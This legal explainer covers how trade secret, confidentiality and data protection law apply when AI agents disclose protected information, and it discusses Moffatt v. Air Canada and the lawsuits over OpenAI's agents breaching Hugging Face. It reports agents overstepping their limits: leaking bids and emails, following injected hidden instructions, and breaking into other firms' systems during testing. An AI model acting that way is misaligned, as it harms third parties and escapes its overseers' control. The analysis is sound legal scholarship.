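# Legal duties of organisations whose AI systems disclose protected information

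## What the law protects and how AI systems disclose it

Organisations that use AI systems usually give them access to information that the law protects. This includes trade secrets, information that clients or business partners shared in confidence, and personal data, which means information about an identified or identifiable living person. A disclosure happens when such information becomes available to anyone not entitled to it, inside or outside the organisation. The organisation may then owe compensation, face action by a regulator, or lose a right of its own. Trade secret law, the law of confidence and data protection law all predate the technology and overlap on this subject, which no single statute covers.

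In November 2025, Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the Indian software company Zoho, received an email from the founder of a start-up who wanted Zoho to buy the business. According to The Week's *“It was my fault” AI agent leaks biz secrets to Zoho’s Vembu* (2025), the email also named a competing bidder and the price that bidder had offered. Vembu then received a second email from the start-up founder's "browser AI agent", which apologised for disclosing confidential information and added, "it was my fault as the AI agent". According to Business Today's *'It was my fault': Sridhar Vembu says startup AI leaked private talks* (2025), the agent sent the apology without the founder's direct input.

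This account rests entirely on Vembu's online post, which named neither the founder nor the start-up. According to the post, as quoted by NDTV, the first email came "from a startup founder", so only the apology attributes the mistake to software. Some readers suspected that the founder had disclosed the rival's price deliberately and blamed the agent to look innocent. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, accept the account and treat it as a case of an agent that found sensitive commercial information and passed it to an outsider. That reading is plausible but unproven. The question matters less to the rival bidder, whose price was disclosed either way.

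The start-up in this story is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or services. The company behind the browser agent is a provider, which supplies the AI model or service to the deployer. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over several steps using tools such as email, files and web services. With a plain chatbot, a person still has to act on a bad answer, but an agent with an email account can send that answer to Zoho on its own.

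### How the information gets out

Disclosure happens by four main routes: a person enters information into a service that another company runs; a system shows stored information to someone not entitled to it; an agent sends or publishes that information; or an agent obtains information that belongs to another organisation.

Entering information into someone else's service is the oldest of these and doesn't require an agent. When an employee pastes a contract into a chatbot, the text ends up on the provider's servers. The provider may train a model on it, and models can reproduce pieces of their training data. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that in 2023 Amazon warned staff against sharing confidential information with ChatGPT after finding outputs that closely resembled its own data. The resemblance is weak evidence that the model was trained on Amazon's data, since a model can produce similar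 text without having seen it.

The provider may also fail to secure the data it holds. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews found that 302.ai, an AI service, had left 17.6 million files exposed in a storage bucket, according to Tech Times' *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026). The files included more than 144,000 chat logs containing personal information. Nobody confirmed any malicious access, but that offers only limited reassurance to a firm whose staff had entered client matters into the service. Many deployers buy enterprise terms, a business contract that limits how the provider may retain, use and disclose what users enter. Such a contract can forbid training on the data, and limiting retention reduces how much a leak can expose, but the contract can't prevent the provider from leaving a storage bucket open.

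An AI system can also disclose information to the wrong person without anyone typing a secret into an outside service. Gardhouse and colleagues mention the South Korean chatbot Lee Luda, which in 2021 revealed users' names and home addresses in conversation. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a deliberate test of the same weakness in an agent. The researchers set up a new agent for a fictional owner called Danny and planted sensitive details in his emails without marking them as secret. When someone other than Danny politely asked for the emails, the agent handed them over, including secrets about Danny and a personal secret about a woman called Natalie. This is a single case study with an invented inbox, so it shows that such disclosures can happen but not how often they do.

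Disclosure inside a company also counts. The Information reported that a Meta engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum, and the agent posted a reply without approval. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports that an employee acted on the advice, and that engineers could then access large amounts of company and user data without authorisation for over two hours. Meta graded the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest level, and said that "no user data was mishandled". On this account, an AI system can cause a disclosure without accessing the information itself, by giving bad advice that a person follows.

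Sending and publishing are what agents add. The Zoho email belongs here, and so, on a much larger scale, do the screenshots that Corvin (2026), in *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*, describes: more than 13,000 images that AI agents had put in public repositories, with customer records and unreleased features visible in some of them. Less autonomous tools did similar things earlier. The OECD's *AI Meeting Assistants Leak Confidential Business Conversations* (2024) records that transcription tools automatically sent sensitive discussions to unintended recipients after meetings, and that a potential deal collapsed as a result. (The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents with AI-generated summaries, so the details deserve some caution.)

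Unlike these disclosures, prompt injection requires an attacker, who places text where an AI system will read it and words it so that the system treats it as an instruction. *9 Insidious Ways that AI Agents Increase Your Risk*, a client alert from the law firm Shumaker, lists emails, websites, source code comments, calendar invitations and support tickets among the places where the text can appear. The agent reads the text during an ordinary task and carries out the attacker's instruction as though it were part of the job. The OECD's *Agent AI Causes Data Breach by Leaking Sensitive User Information* (2026) reports that the browser agent Comet followed hidden instructions and leaked a user's one-time password, the short code that confirms a login. The attacker in such a case needs no access to the victim's accounts, because the agent already has it.

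When an agent obtains information that belongs to another organisation, any complaint is against the deployer, however well it protects its own secrets. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Read Confidential Records at Indian Firms During Testing* reported in October 2026 that agents still under evaluation had read confidential files at several Indian businesses. The businesses did not notice, and any that found out did so because the model providers volunteered the information.

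### Three bodies of law

A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. The American definition, in the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), covers financial and business information as well as formulas and designs. The European definition, in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), requires "reasonable steps under the circumstances" to keep the information secret. Dubey (2026) explains in *Trade Secret Protection in the European Union* that protection varied a good deal between member states before the directive. The United Kingdom adopted the European definition as a member state and has kept it.

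Taking reasonable measures to keep information secret is a condition of the owner's own right, not a duty to others. A company that gives an agent unrestricted access to its formula files does not, by that alone, legally wrong anyone. But it may lose a later lawsuit against a competitor who obtains the formula, because a court may find that there was no trade secret to take. The company would also have little other protection. EUR-Lex's *EU rules on protecting trade secrets* notes that independent discovery of the same information is lawful, so a trade secret never gave its owner a monopoly like a patent's.

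A deployer can be sued over a secret that belongs to someone else. In American law, misappropriation includes disclosing another's trade secret without consent while knowing, or having reason to know, that it came with a duty to keep it secret. Acquiring a secret can also be unlawful. The American statute counts electronic espionage among the "improper means", and the European directive, as outlined by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), treats acquisition through unauthorised access as unlawful. An agent that happens to access another firm's files therefore raises the questions of whether the acquisition was unlawful and whose knowledge counts when software obtained the secret.

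Recipients can be liable too. Under the American definition, a person who learns a trade secret through an accident or mistake may not use or disclose it if they had reason to know of the mistake before making a material change of position, for instance by spending money in reliance on the information. Under a rule of this kind, the apology to Vembu could have been useful, because a message such as "this was confidential and should not have reached you" changes the reader's legal position, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. Nothing suggests that American law governed the email, however, and a bid price may or may not qualify as a trade secret.

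A duty of confidence is an obligation not to disclose or misuse information that someone else has entrusted. It can arise from a contract, a profession or the circumstances, and the deployer owes it to whoever entrusted the information. The information does not need market value, so a client's plan to divorce can be as confidential as a client's recipe. In the Zoho story, the obvious claimant is the rival bidder, because parties to acquisition talks commonly sign confidentiality agreements. Carelessness may end a deployer's legal protection for its own trade secrets, but it does not release the deployer from its promises to a client. Depending on how those promises are worded, a disclosure may break them even if the deployer was careful.

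Organisations owe data protection duties to the people the data describe, who may never have dealt with the deployer. In the *Agents of Chaos* test, for example, Natalie had only written to Danny or appeared in Danny's mail. The main instrument in the European Union is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the United Kingdom has its own version. Both distinguish the controller, which decides why and how personal data are used, from the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. A deployer is commonly the controller and its provider the processor. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act leaves the processing of personal data mostly to the GDPR. They also show how an agent can mishandle data it is entitled to hold. An assistant booking a medical appointment may need to pass on the patient's medical history, but should not disclose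 the patient's finances. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists the Federal Trade Commission and state privacy statutes as the United States counterpart.

Regulators also enforce these duties, and they need not wait for a victim to sue. *Bee Cheng Hiang customers’ e-mail addresses exposed* (Chee, 2026) describes a case in Singapore in which a food company's employee asked an AI tool to write a program for a mass email. The program sent the email in batches of 1,000 and showed each recipient every address in the batch, exposing the addresses of more than 95,000 customers. The regulator found no evidence of further misuse and found that the tool had not malfunctioned. It blamed human error and pointed to weak testing (the employee had checked activity logs but never looked at the test email itself), no supervisory review, and no policy on AI tools. The company only had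 to give a voluntary undertaking to improve, although the statute allows fines of up to S$1 million or 10% of turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher.

Outside these specific rules, three concepts from general liability law are relevant. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take the care that a reasonable person or firm would take. Strict liability applies even without such a failure. Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for wrongs that a worker commits in the course of the work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes European tort law as still based on fault, since the proposed AI Liability Directive was dropped in February 2025. However, it lists strict liability for defective products, including software and AI, under a separate directive. Courts have said little about whether an AI agent resembles a defective product or a careless employee.

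The remedies also differ. For trade secrets, the United States Code's *§ 1836. Civil proceedings* gives the owner three years to bring a civil claim, starting when it discovered the misappropriation or should have discovered it. A court can award damages for the owner's actual loss and any further gain to the wrongdoer, or set a reasonable royalty instead.

| Body of law | What it protects | Who can sue or fine | Standard | Remedy |
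|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secret law | Information with economic value because it is secret | The owner | Reasonable measures by the owner; for most claims, a defendant who knew or had reason to know | Injunction and damages; in the US, up to twice the damages on top for wilful and malicious conduct |
| Duty of confidence | Whatever another person or firm entrusted | Whoever entrusted it; professional bodies can discipline their members | What the contract, profession or circumstances demand | Injunction and damages; professional sanctions |
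| Data protection law | Personal data | The people the data describe; regulators | Security appropriate to the risk, and use only for proper purposes | Compensation; orders and fines |

One folder can contain trade secrets, confidential information and personal data. Suppose that an accountancy firm uses an agent to send out documents, and the agent attaches one client's folder to an email for another client. The folder holds the first client's production costs, a memo about a factory it plans to close, and the payroll. The production costs may well be a trade secret, the memo is confidential, and the payroll is personal data about several hundred employees. The client can sue over the costs and the memo, the employees can claim compensation, and a regulator can open an investigation. Shumaker's alert similarly warns that an agent's disclosure could have consequences under privacy law, trigger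 contractual notice duties and end trade secret protection.

A small change in the facts can defeat one claim but not the others. If the client had been sending its production costs to suppliers for years with no restriction, the trade secret claim probably fails, but the accountants' promise to keep the folder confidential still binds them. If the payroll contained only totals, from which nobody could identify an employee, data protection law does not apply to it. If the recipient deletes the email unread, the trade secret is probably intact, but the accountants may still have broken their promise to the client, and they still have to work out what to tell the regulator.

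## Establishing who answers for what the agent did

For some claims, it hardly matters that the accountancy firm's agent, rather than a person, attached one client's folder to an email to another client. A contractual promise to keep a file confidential usually binds the firm whoever or whatever breaks it, and data protection law assigns duties by role, to a controller or a processor. The distinction matters more in negligence and trade secret law, where a claim usually depends on the defendant's care or knowledge. A court would first ask whether the agent itself can be responsible, then whether its act counts as the firm's, and finally how much of the loss the provider should bear.

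### The agent as a defendant

An AI system is not a legal person in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom. It owns nothing, so even if a court could give a judgment against it, there would be nothing to collect. The term "AI agent" is misleading because in law an agent is a person who acts for someone else. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of case law that American courts often follow, classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when a program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected.

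The best-known decision on this question is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small claims tribunal in British Columbia. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. According to another page of the site, the airline accepted no claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. It argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

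*Moffatt* binds no other court, and the tribunal could treat the chatbot as part of Air Canada's website, whereas an agent that logs into other companies' services isn't part of anyone's website. Still, a German court took a similar line in June 2026, in a dispute with much more at stake. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results, treating them as an expression of Google's own business. Google's argument that users can check the summaries themselves failed, as had Air Canada's argument that customers could check its other web page.

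California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that it autonomously caused the plaintiff's alleged harm. The plaintiff must still prove every element of an ordinary claim, because the bill does not itself make anyone liable. The defendant keeps its other defences and may bring evidence that something else caused the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that another person or company was partly at fault.

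The accountants could therefore argue that the recipient already knew the production costs, or that the provider had shipped a faulty update. Arguments about foreseeability are more difficult, because "nobody could have predicted that the agent would do this" is very close to "the agent did it on its own", and courts have yet to settle where the permitted argument ends and the forbidden one begins. Every published incident also makes it harder to believe that nobody could have predicted what the agent did. The bill is a state law, so its geographical reach is limited and it probably doesn't restrict the defences to a claim under the federal trade secret statute.

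### The agent's act as the deployer's act

Ruling out the agent as a defendant does not by itself make the deployer liable. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose a basis for holding the deployer liable. Many legal rules depend on what a person intended or knew, but they argue that current AI programs have no intentions in the human sense. If the law still required intent, an organisation could escape liability by giving software a job it would otherwise have given to a person.

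Ayres and Balkin's remedy is to use objective standards, which the law already applies to people in many settings. A court can presume that an actor intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions. It can also ignore intention and either ask whether the conduct met a standard of reasonable care or impose strict liability. In each case, the standard applies to the people and companies that design, deploy and use the software. They add that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one.

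This leaves open whether a court should judge the firm's own care or the agent's act. Suppose the accountants chose a well-tested agent, limited its access and checked samples of its work, and it still attached the wrong folder. The firm may well win if the court judges the firm's own care, but it probably loses if the court judges the act as it would a clerk's, because sending a client's papers to a stranger is careless. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, raises the same difficulty from the companies' side, arguing that negligence may be a poor framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents harm third parties. Under negligence, the victims of the remaining accidents would bear the loss themselves.

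Under vicarious liability, an employer must pay for a clerk's careless mistake at work even if it hired, trained and supervised the clerk well. Treating an AI agent like an employee would give the victim of a disclosure the same protection, but the deployer could also use the employer's main defence, that the worker was acting outside the job.

The leading British case on that defence, *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), concerned a data leak. Andrew Skelton, an internal auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons, resented the company for disciplining him. Morrisons gave him the payroll data of its whole workforce to pass to its outside auditors. He did so, but kept a copy, posted the details of nearly 100,000 employees online and sent them to newspapers. More than 9,000 current and former employees sued. Two lower courts held Morrisons vicariously liable, but the Supreme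 Court unanimously reversed them.

The Supreme Court asked whether the disclosure was so closely connected with what Skelton was authorised to do that it could fairly count as done in the ordinary course of employment. Publishing payroll data online was not part of Skelton's job. It was not enough that Morrisons had given Skelton the opportunity to leak the data, or that an unbroken chain of events linked the assigned task to the leak. The motive mattered a great deal, since Skelton was pursuing a personal vendetta against Morrisons and was not trying, even misguidedly, to further its business.

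A deployer might argue that its agent acted outside its task, as an employer can argue about an employee. To do so, it would have to accept that the agent resembles an employee, which would make the deployer answerable for all the agent's ordinary mistakes. Strictly, vicarious liability does not apply, because it requires a wrong by the worker, and software that is not a legal person cannot commit one. A court may instead treat the agent as a tool, as the *Restatement* does. Acting outside its task would then not be a defence, though it may bear on foreseeability.

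Even on the employee analogy, most disclosures by agents seem unlike Skelton's. An agent that attaches the wrong folder is doing its job badly. An agent that emails an outsider against an express instruction is doing its job in a forbidden way, and English courts have held employers liable for that since *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), in which a bus driver obstructed a rival's bus against company orders. The deployer has a slightly better case when an agent follows a planted instruction, because the agent is in effect working for the attacker. But a clerk who is tricked by a fraudster into sending out a file is normally still doing their job, and the agent that gave its owner's emails to a polite stranger in the *Agents of Chaos* test looks more like that clerk than like Skelton.

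The Morrisons defence would fit an agent that turned against its deployer for reasons of its own, but such behaviour would be hard to prove. American law has a similar problem because its test also depends on intent. Under the *Restatement*, an employee's act falls outside the scope of employment when it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. If Ayres and Balkin are right that software has no intentions, a court can only compare what the agent did with what the deployer set it to do.

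Morrisons also had to defeat a claim about its own conduct. The trial judge found the company's security adequate except in one respect, which had not caused the leak. A deployer that gave an agent access to every client folder could still be liable for its own conduct even if it won the argument about the agent's task, because it chose to grant that access.

Knowledge raises a similar problem in trade secret claims, because an agent may obtain another firm's secret without any employee knowing. The Singapore Court of Appeal considered a similar question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after a trading program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price because of a fault on the exchange. To decide what the trading firm knew, the majority looked at the programmer's state of mind from the writing of the program until the trades. That program always gave the same response to the same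 input. With a language model, no programmer chose the particular act, so the natural substitutes are the people who set the task and watched its progress. The phrase "reason to know" helps the claimant because it sets an objective test. Once someone at the deployer finds a competitor's price list among the agent's files, the deployer has actual knowledge, and any later use of the list is the deployer's own act.

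### Sharing the loss with the provider

A deployer that has to pay will want the provider to contribute, and whether it does depends largely on their contract. The large providers' business terms usually include an indemnity, a promise to cover the customer's losses from certain claims by outsiders, typically claims that the service or its output infringes their intellectual property. If the wording also covers trade secrets, the indemnity would help a deployer whose model reproduced an outsider's trade secret that it had learned in training.

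The provider's indemnity is much less useful to the accountants. Indemnities commonly exclude claims arising from the customer's input, from the customer's changes to the service, or from combining the service with other companies' products. The client's folder was the firm's own input, and an agent that sends email nearly always combines a model with another company's email system. Some terms instead require the customer to indemnify the provider for claims about the customer's data.

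Besides the indemnity, the contract usually caps the provider's liability, often at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. If the accountants paid $60,000 and the disclosure cost them $2 million, such a cap would leave them $1.94 million short even if the provider were entirely to blame. Large customers can sometimes negotiate a higher cap for breaches of confidentiality, and a deployer can insure part of the rest. The cap does not bind an outsider such as the injured client, who never signed the contract. But a negligence claim against the provider would meet another obstacle, because a leaked price list causes no physical injury or property damage, and courts in the United States and Britain are reluctant to compensate purely financial loss in negligence unless the parties had some special relationship.

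The EU's product liability directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, imposes strict liability on manufacturers and covers AI systems placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A deployer that substantially modifies an AI system outside the original manufacturer's control can count as its manufacturer.

The directive does not, however, treat the leak of a secret as damage. It compensates death, personal injury (including medically recognised harm to psychological health), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Only natural persons can claim, and they cannot claim for property used exclusively for professional purposes or for data used for professional purposes. The recitals distinguish destroyed data from leaked data, and state that pure economic loss and privacy infringements do not by themselves trigger liability. If a defective agent deletes a family's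 photographs, the family may have a claim, but if the agent emails the photographs to a stranger, the family has to rely on other law, such as the GDPR. A person who developed a medically recognised psychological illness because of a leak could perhaps argue for an exception, but the accountants' client cannot claim under the directive because it is a company.

In the United States, Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. Senate Bill 189 removed that duty of care in 2026. The change has little effect on victims of a disclosure, because the duty never covered leaks. However, a court looking for a standard of care for AI systems now has one fewer statute to borrow from and must rely on general negligence law.

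The state of that general law matters more because the White House wants lawsuits, rather than new rules, to keep AI safe, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Stanciuc also reports that experts doubt American law covers agents that go rogue. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also finds fundamental gaps in liability, especially for the companies that develop the models.

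Providers are uncertain as well. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned investors in the prospectus for its share sale that agents acting for users could expose it to large and unpredictable claims. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, the uncertainties it listed included how far its contracts would protect it. A prospectus is a defensive document that lists nearly everything that could go wrong, so the warning does not show that Anthropic expects to lose such cases. The remark about contracts still matters to deployers, because they pay more of a claim if the limits in a provider's contract hold.

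### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident has led to the first prominent American lawsuits over who is responsible when an agent obtains another organisation's information.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and to several credentials that its services used. The company was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' or partners' data, and it did not yet know whose model was responsible. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's later technical report added that the agents it was testing had downloaded four private code repositories. The agents had also read 956 secrets stored in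 OpenAI's own systems.

Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems. California alleges that some of these agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses. Private code may well be a trade secret and employee records are personal data, so the agents appear to have reached at least two kinds of legally protected information.

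On 21 July OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its models were responsible, and that they had acted during an internal evaluation for which it had reduced their tendency to refuse. It was therefore both the developer and the user of the agents. It described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test, and said they had gone to extreme lengths to reach a narrow goal. That description would make a Morrisons defence very difficult, because Skelton leaked the payroll to hurt his employer, whereas these agents, by OpenAI's account, were trying to do what OpenAI had asked.

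Within weeks, in August, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI to demand that it preserve its records and stop the tests until it could show that it could run them safely. They contended that it may have broken consumer protection and data privacy statutes, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama followed with a subpoena on 24 August. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) names the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act as a basis for the investigation. A consumer protection statute is an odd fit for a break-in at another company, but it appeals to attorneys general because it lets the state act without waiting for Hugging Face to complain.

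A nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), not Hugging Face, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach in a California state court on 29 September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) sets out LASST's legal theory. LASST alleges that OpenAI violated California's computer crime statute, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer system, or causing someone to access it, without permission. It relies on section 1714.46 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents, and argues that OpenAI is responsible as "both the developer and deployer". It brings the case under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private plaintiff sue over a business practice that is unlawful under another statute.

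That last step requires LASST to show an injury of its own. It says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public about the incident instead of working on other projects. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar injury in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where a doctors' association had spent staff time countering an insurer's policy. The court excluded time spent on the lawsuit itself, so LASST will have to show that its briefings served a separate purpose.

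LASST may have more trouble with the word "knowingly". Section 1714.46 removes a defence, but a plaintiff still has to prove knowledge. Lotz reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026) that LASST alleges employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". LASST also alleges that the agents themselves acted knowingly. To support this, it can cite a study of the incident by METR, a research nonprofit, which found that some agents' written reasoning described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical".

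The two allegations depend on different views of what an agent is. If a court accepts that software can know things, it could attribute that knowledge to OpenAI, much as courts often treat a company as knowing what its employees learn at work. If the court follows Ayres and Balkin, the written reasoning doesn't prove a guilty mind. It could still be evidence against OpenAI, because a company that can read such text has a reason to monitor it. The second argument seems safer for LASST, since it doesn't require a judge to decide whether a language model knows anything.

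OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", though it also described the incident as serious and pointed to the measures it had taken since. LASST seeks injunctions and legal fees, but not damages. One of the injunctions would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, whether directly or through its agents. If a court granted it in those words, the parties could again dispute whether OpenAI had acted "knowingly" after another incident.

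California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a separate suit on 16 November that avoids part of this difficulty. The state claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance and that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. This claim matters because section 1714.46 still allows a defendant to dispute foreseeability. The state adds that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The admission should help the state show that incidents after the first few were foreseeable, provided that OpenAI already knew about the earlier ones.

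Accounts differ on when OpenAI knew about the activity. In its July statement, OpenAI said that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The accounts might describe different parts of the activity, but both are awkward for OpenAI because early discovery raises the question of why the attack went on for two and a half days, and late discovery suggests poor monitoring.

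California is seeking an injunction, the profits from the allegedly unlawful practices and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. California courts have sometimes counted each person who received a misleading statement instead, which would make the penalty enormous for a company with OpenAI's audience. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes the company's reply that the suit appears to single it out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. This is a weak defence, because a danger that every laboratory has identified is foreseeable. The reply may still be true, and it might persuade a regulator to write rules for the whole industry.

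Neither suit would compensate Hugging Face, or the people whose employee records the agents reached, for their losses. The suits are also unlikely to settle how a deployer and a provider share a loss, because OpenAI was both. If an ordinary company had bought the same agents and set them the same task, it could have offered evidence of OpenAI's fault under section 1714.46, and OpenAI could have pointed to the task the company set, the access it gave the agents and its failure to supervise them.

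## Keeping trade secret protection when an AI system handles the secret

Private code, like that in the four repositories that OpenAI's agents downloaded, is a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. Defendants in trade secret lawsuits therefore often argue that the claimant's security was inadequate. If a company lets an AI system handle its formulas or price lists and later sues a competitor for taking them, the competitor's lawyers will probably check its provider contract, access settings and chatbot policy for signs of carelessness.

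### The statutory tests

The main American statute, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA), gives owners a civil claim in federal court, alongside any claims under state law. Its definition of a trade secret is structured much like the one in the EU directive, and a claimant has to satisfy every element.

| Element | United States (DTSA) | European Union (Directive 2016/943) |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of information | Financial, business, scientific, technical, economic or engineering information in any form | Any information, except trivial information and the ordinary experience and skills of employees |
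| Secrecy | Not generally known to, or readily ascertainable through proper means by, another person who could profit from it | Not generally known among, or readily accessible to, people who normally deal with that kind of information |
| Value | Independent economic value, actual or potential, that comes from the secrecy | Commercial value because it is secret |
| Measures | Reasonable measures by the owner | Reasonable steps under the circumstances by the person lawfully in control |

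In both tests, secrecy depends on what potential users of the information know. The DTSA replaced "the public" in the American definition with "another person who can obtain economic value", according to the amendment notes in the United States Code. A process that the public has never heard of therefore fails the test if every competitor knows it. A combination of publicly known parts can also be secret. The European Union directive protects information that is unknown "in the precise configuration and assembly of its components", and the American definition includes compilations. A customer list may therefore qualify even if each customer's name is public.

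Neither text defines reasonable measures. The directive's preamble mentions that owners are expected to exercise a duty of care in keeping their secrets and monitoring their use, but it does so to justify time limits on lawsuits. Courts have had to work out the standard case by case.

### What courts accept as reasonable measures

*Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991) is the American case that best explains the standard. Rockwell made newspaper printing presses and hired independent machine shops to make some replacement parts. Each shop needed a drawing showing the part's dimensions, materials and method of manufacture. During the lawsuit, 100 of these drawings turned up at DEV, a competitor whose president had once worked for Rockwell. Another former Rockwell employee had joined DEV after a security guard caught him taking drawings out of the plant. DEV argued that the drawings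 were not trade secrets because Rockwell had made only perfunctory efforts to protect them.

The evidence on that point was mixed. Rockwell kept the drawings in a vault, admitted only authorised employees with identification, and made its 200 engineers and all the machine shops sign confidentiality agreements. But the engineers and shops could make copies, and tens of thousands were circulating outside the vault. Rockwell never enforced the requirement in the shops' agreements to return the drawings after each order, and it let unsuccessful bidders keep theirs.

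The trial judge ruled for DEV without a trial, and the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit reversed that ruling. In the opinion, which WIPO publishes in its collection of judgments, Judge Richard Posner asked whether the added security from a further precaution would have been worth the cost. If Rockwell had banned copying, for example, a team of engineers would have had to share a single drawing. Posner concluded that "perfect security is not optimum security", and that a judge can decide the question without a trial only in an extreme case. The court found only that a reasonable jury could think Rockwell had done enough.

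Posner also explained that the law requires precautions because they are evidence of both the secret's value and wrongdoing. Few companies spend money protecting worthless information, and a competitor is less likely to have obtained a well-guarded drawing honestly. If access logs show that only three engineers and one AI agent opened a formula, the owner can argue that a rival who has it probably got it improperly. That argument is weaker if the agent can open every folder and keeps no logs, even if it never leaks anything.

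*Rockwell* is 35 years old and applied Illinois law, but later cases are consistent with its approach, and owners who do almost nothing to protect their secrets still lose. HuffPost's *Trade Secrets May Be Lost* describes *Fail-Safe v. A.O. Smith*, in which the same appeals court considered a company that shared information with a potential business partner without taking any measures to protect it. In *Abrasic 90 v. Weldcote Metals*, a federal judge in Chicago held that even sensitive and valuable information is not a trade secret if its owner did not take adequate steps to protect it (Steinmeyer, 2019).

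Greenberg Traurig's *Trade Secrets Year in Review 2025* reports that the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that confidentiality agreements in employment contracts can be enough for a claim to survive a motion to dismiss at the start of a lawsuit. The owner may still lose at trial if those agreements were its only precaution. The National Law Review notes that courts judge the precautions in place at the time of the alleged misappropriation, so a company cannot defend its claim over a leak by pointing to a policy it adopted afterwards.

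### *Trinidad v. OpenAI*

The first American decision to apply these rules to information a user typed into a chatbot came on 5 January 2026. Rebecca Trinidad, who had no lawyer, claimed to have invented several AI "protocols and frameworks" while using ChatGPT, including a way to make it retain memory between conversations. She alleged that OpenAI had taken these inventions and sold them as its own features. In its *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the case without letting her amend the complaint.

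On the trade secret claim, the judge noted that Trinidad had not described any measures to keep the frameworks secret. By her own account, she had developed them in ChatGPT, which meant giving them to OpenAI. Trinidad replied that OpenAI's terms made her the owner of whatever ChatGPT produced for her, but the judge answered that ownership does not make information secret. Trinidad also argued that her consent to the terms was invalid because OpenAI had imposed them on her. The judge considered this irrelevant because the fairness of the contract had no bearing on whether Trinidad had protected the information.

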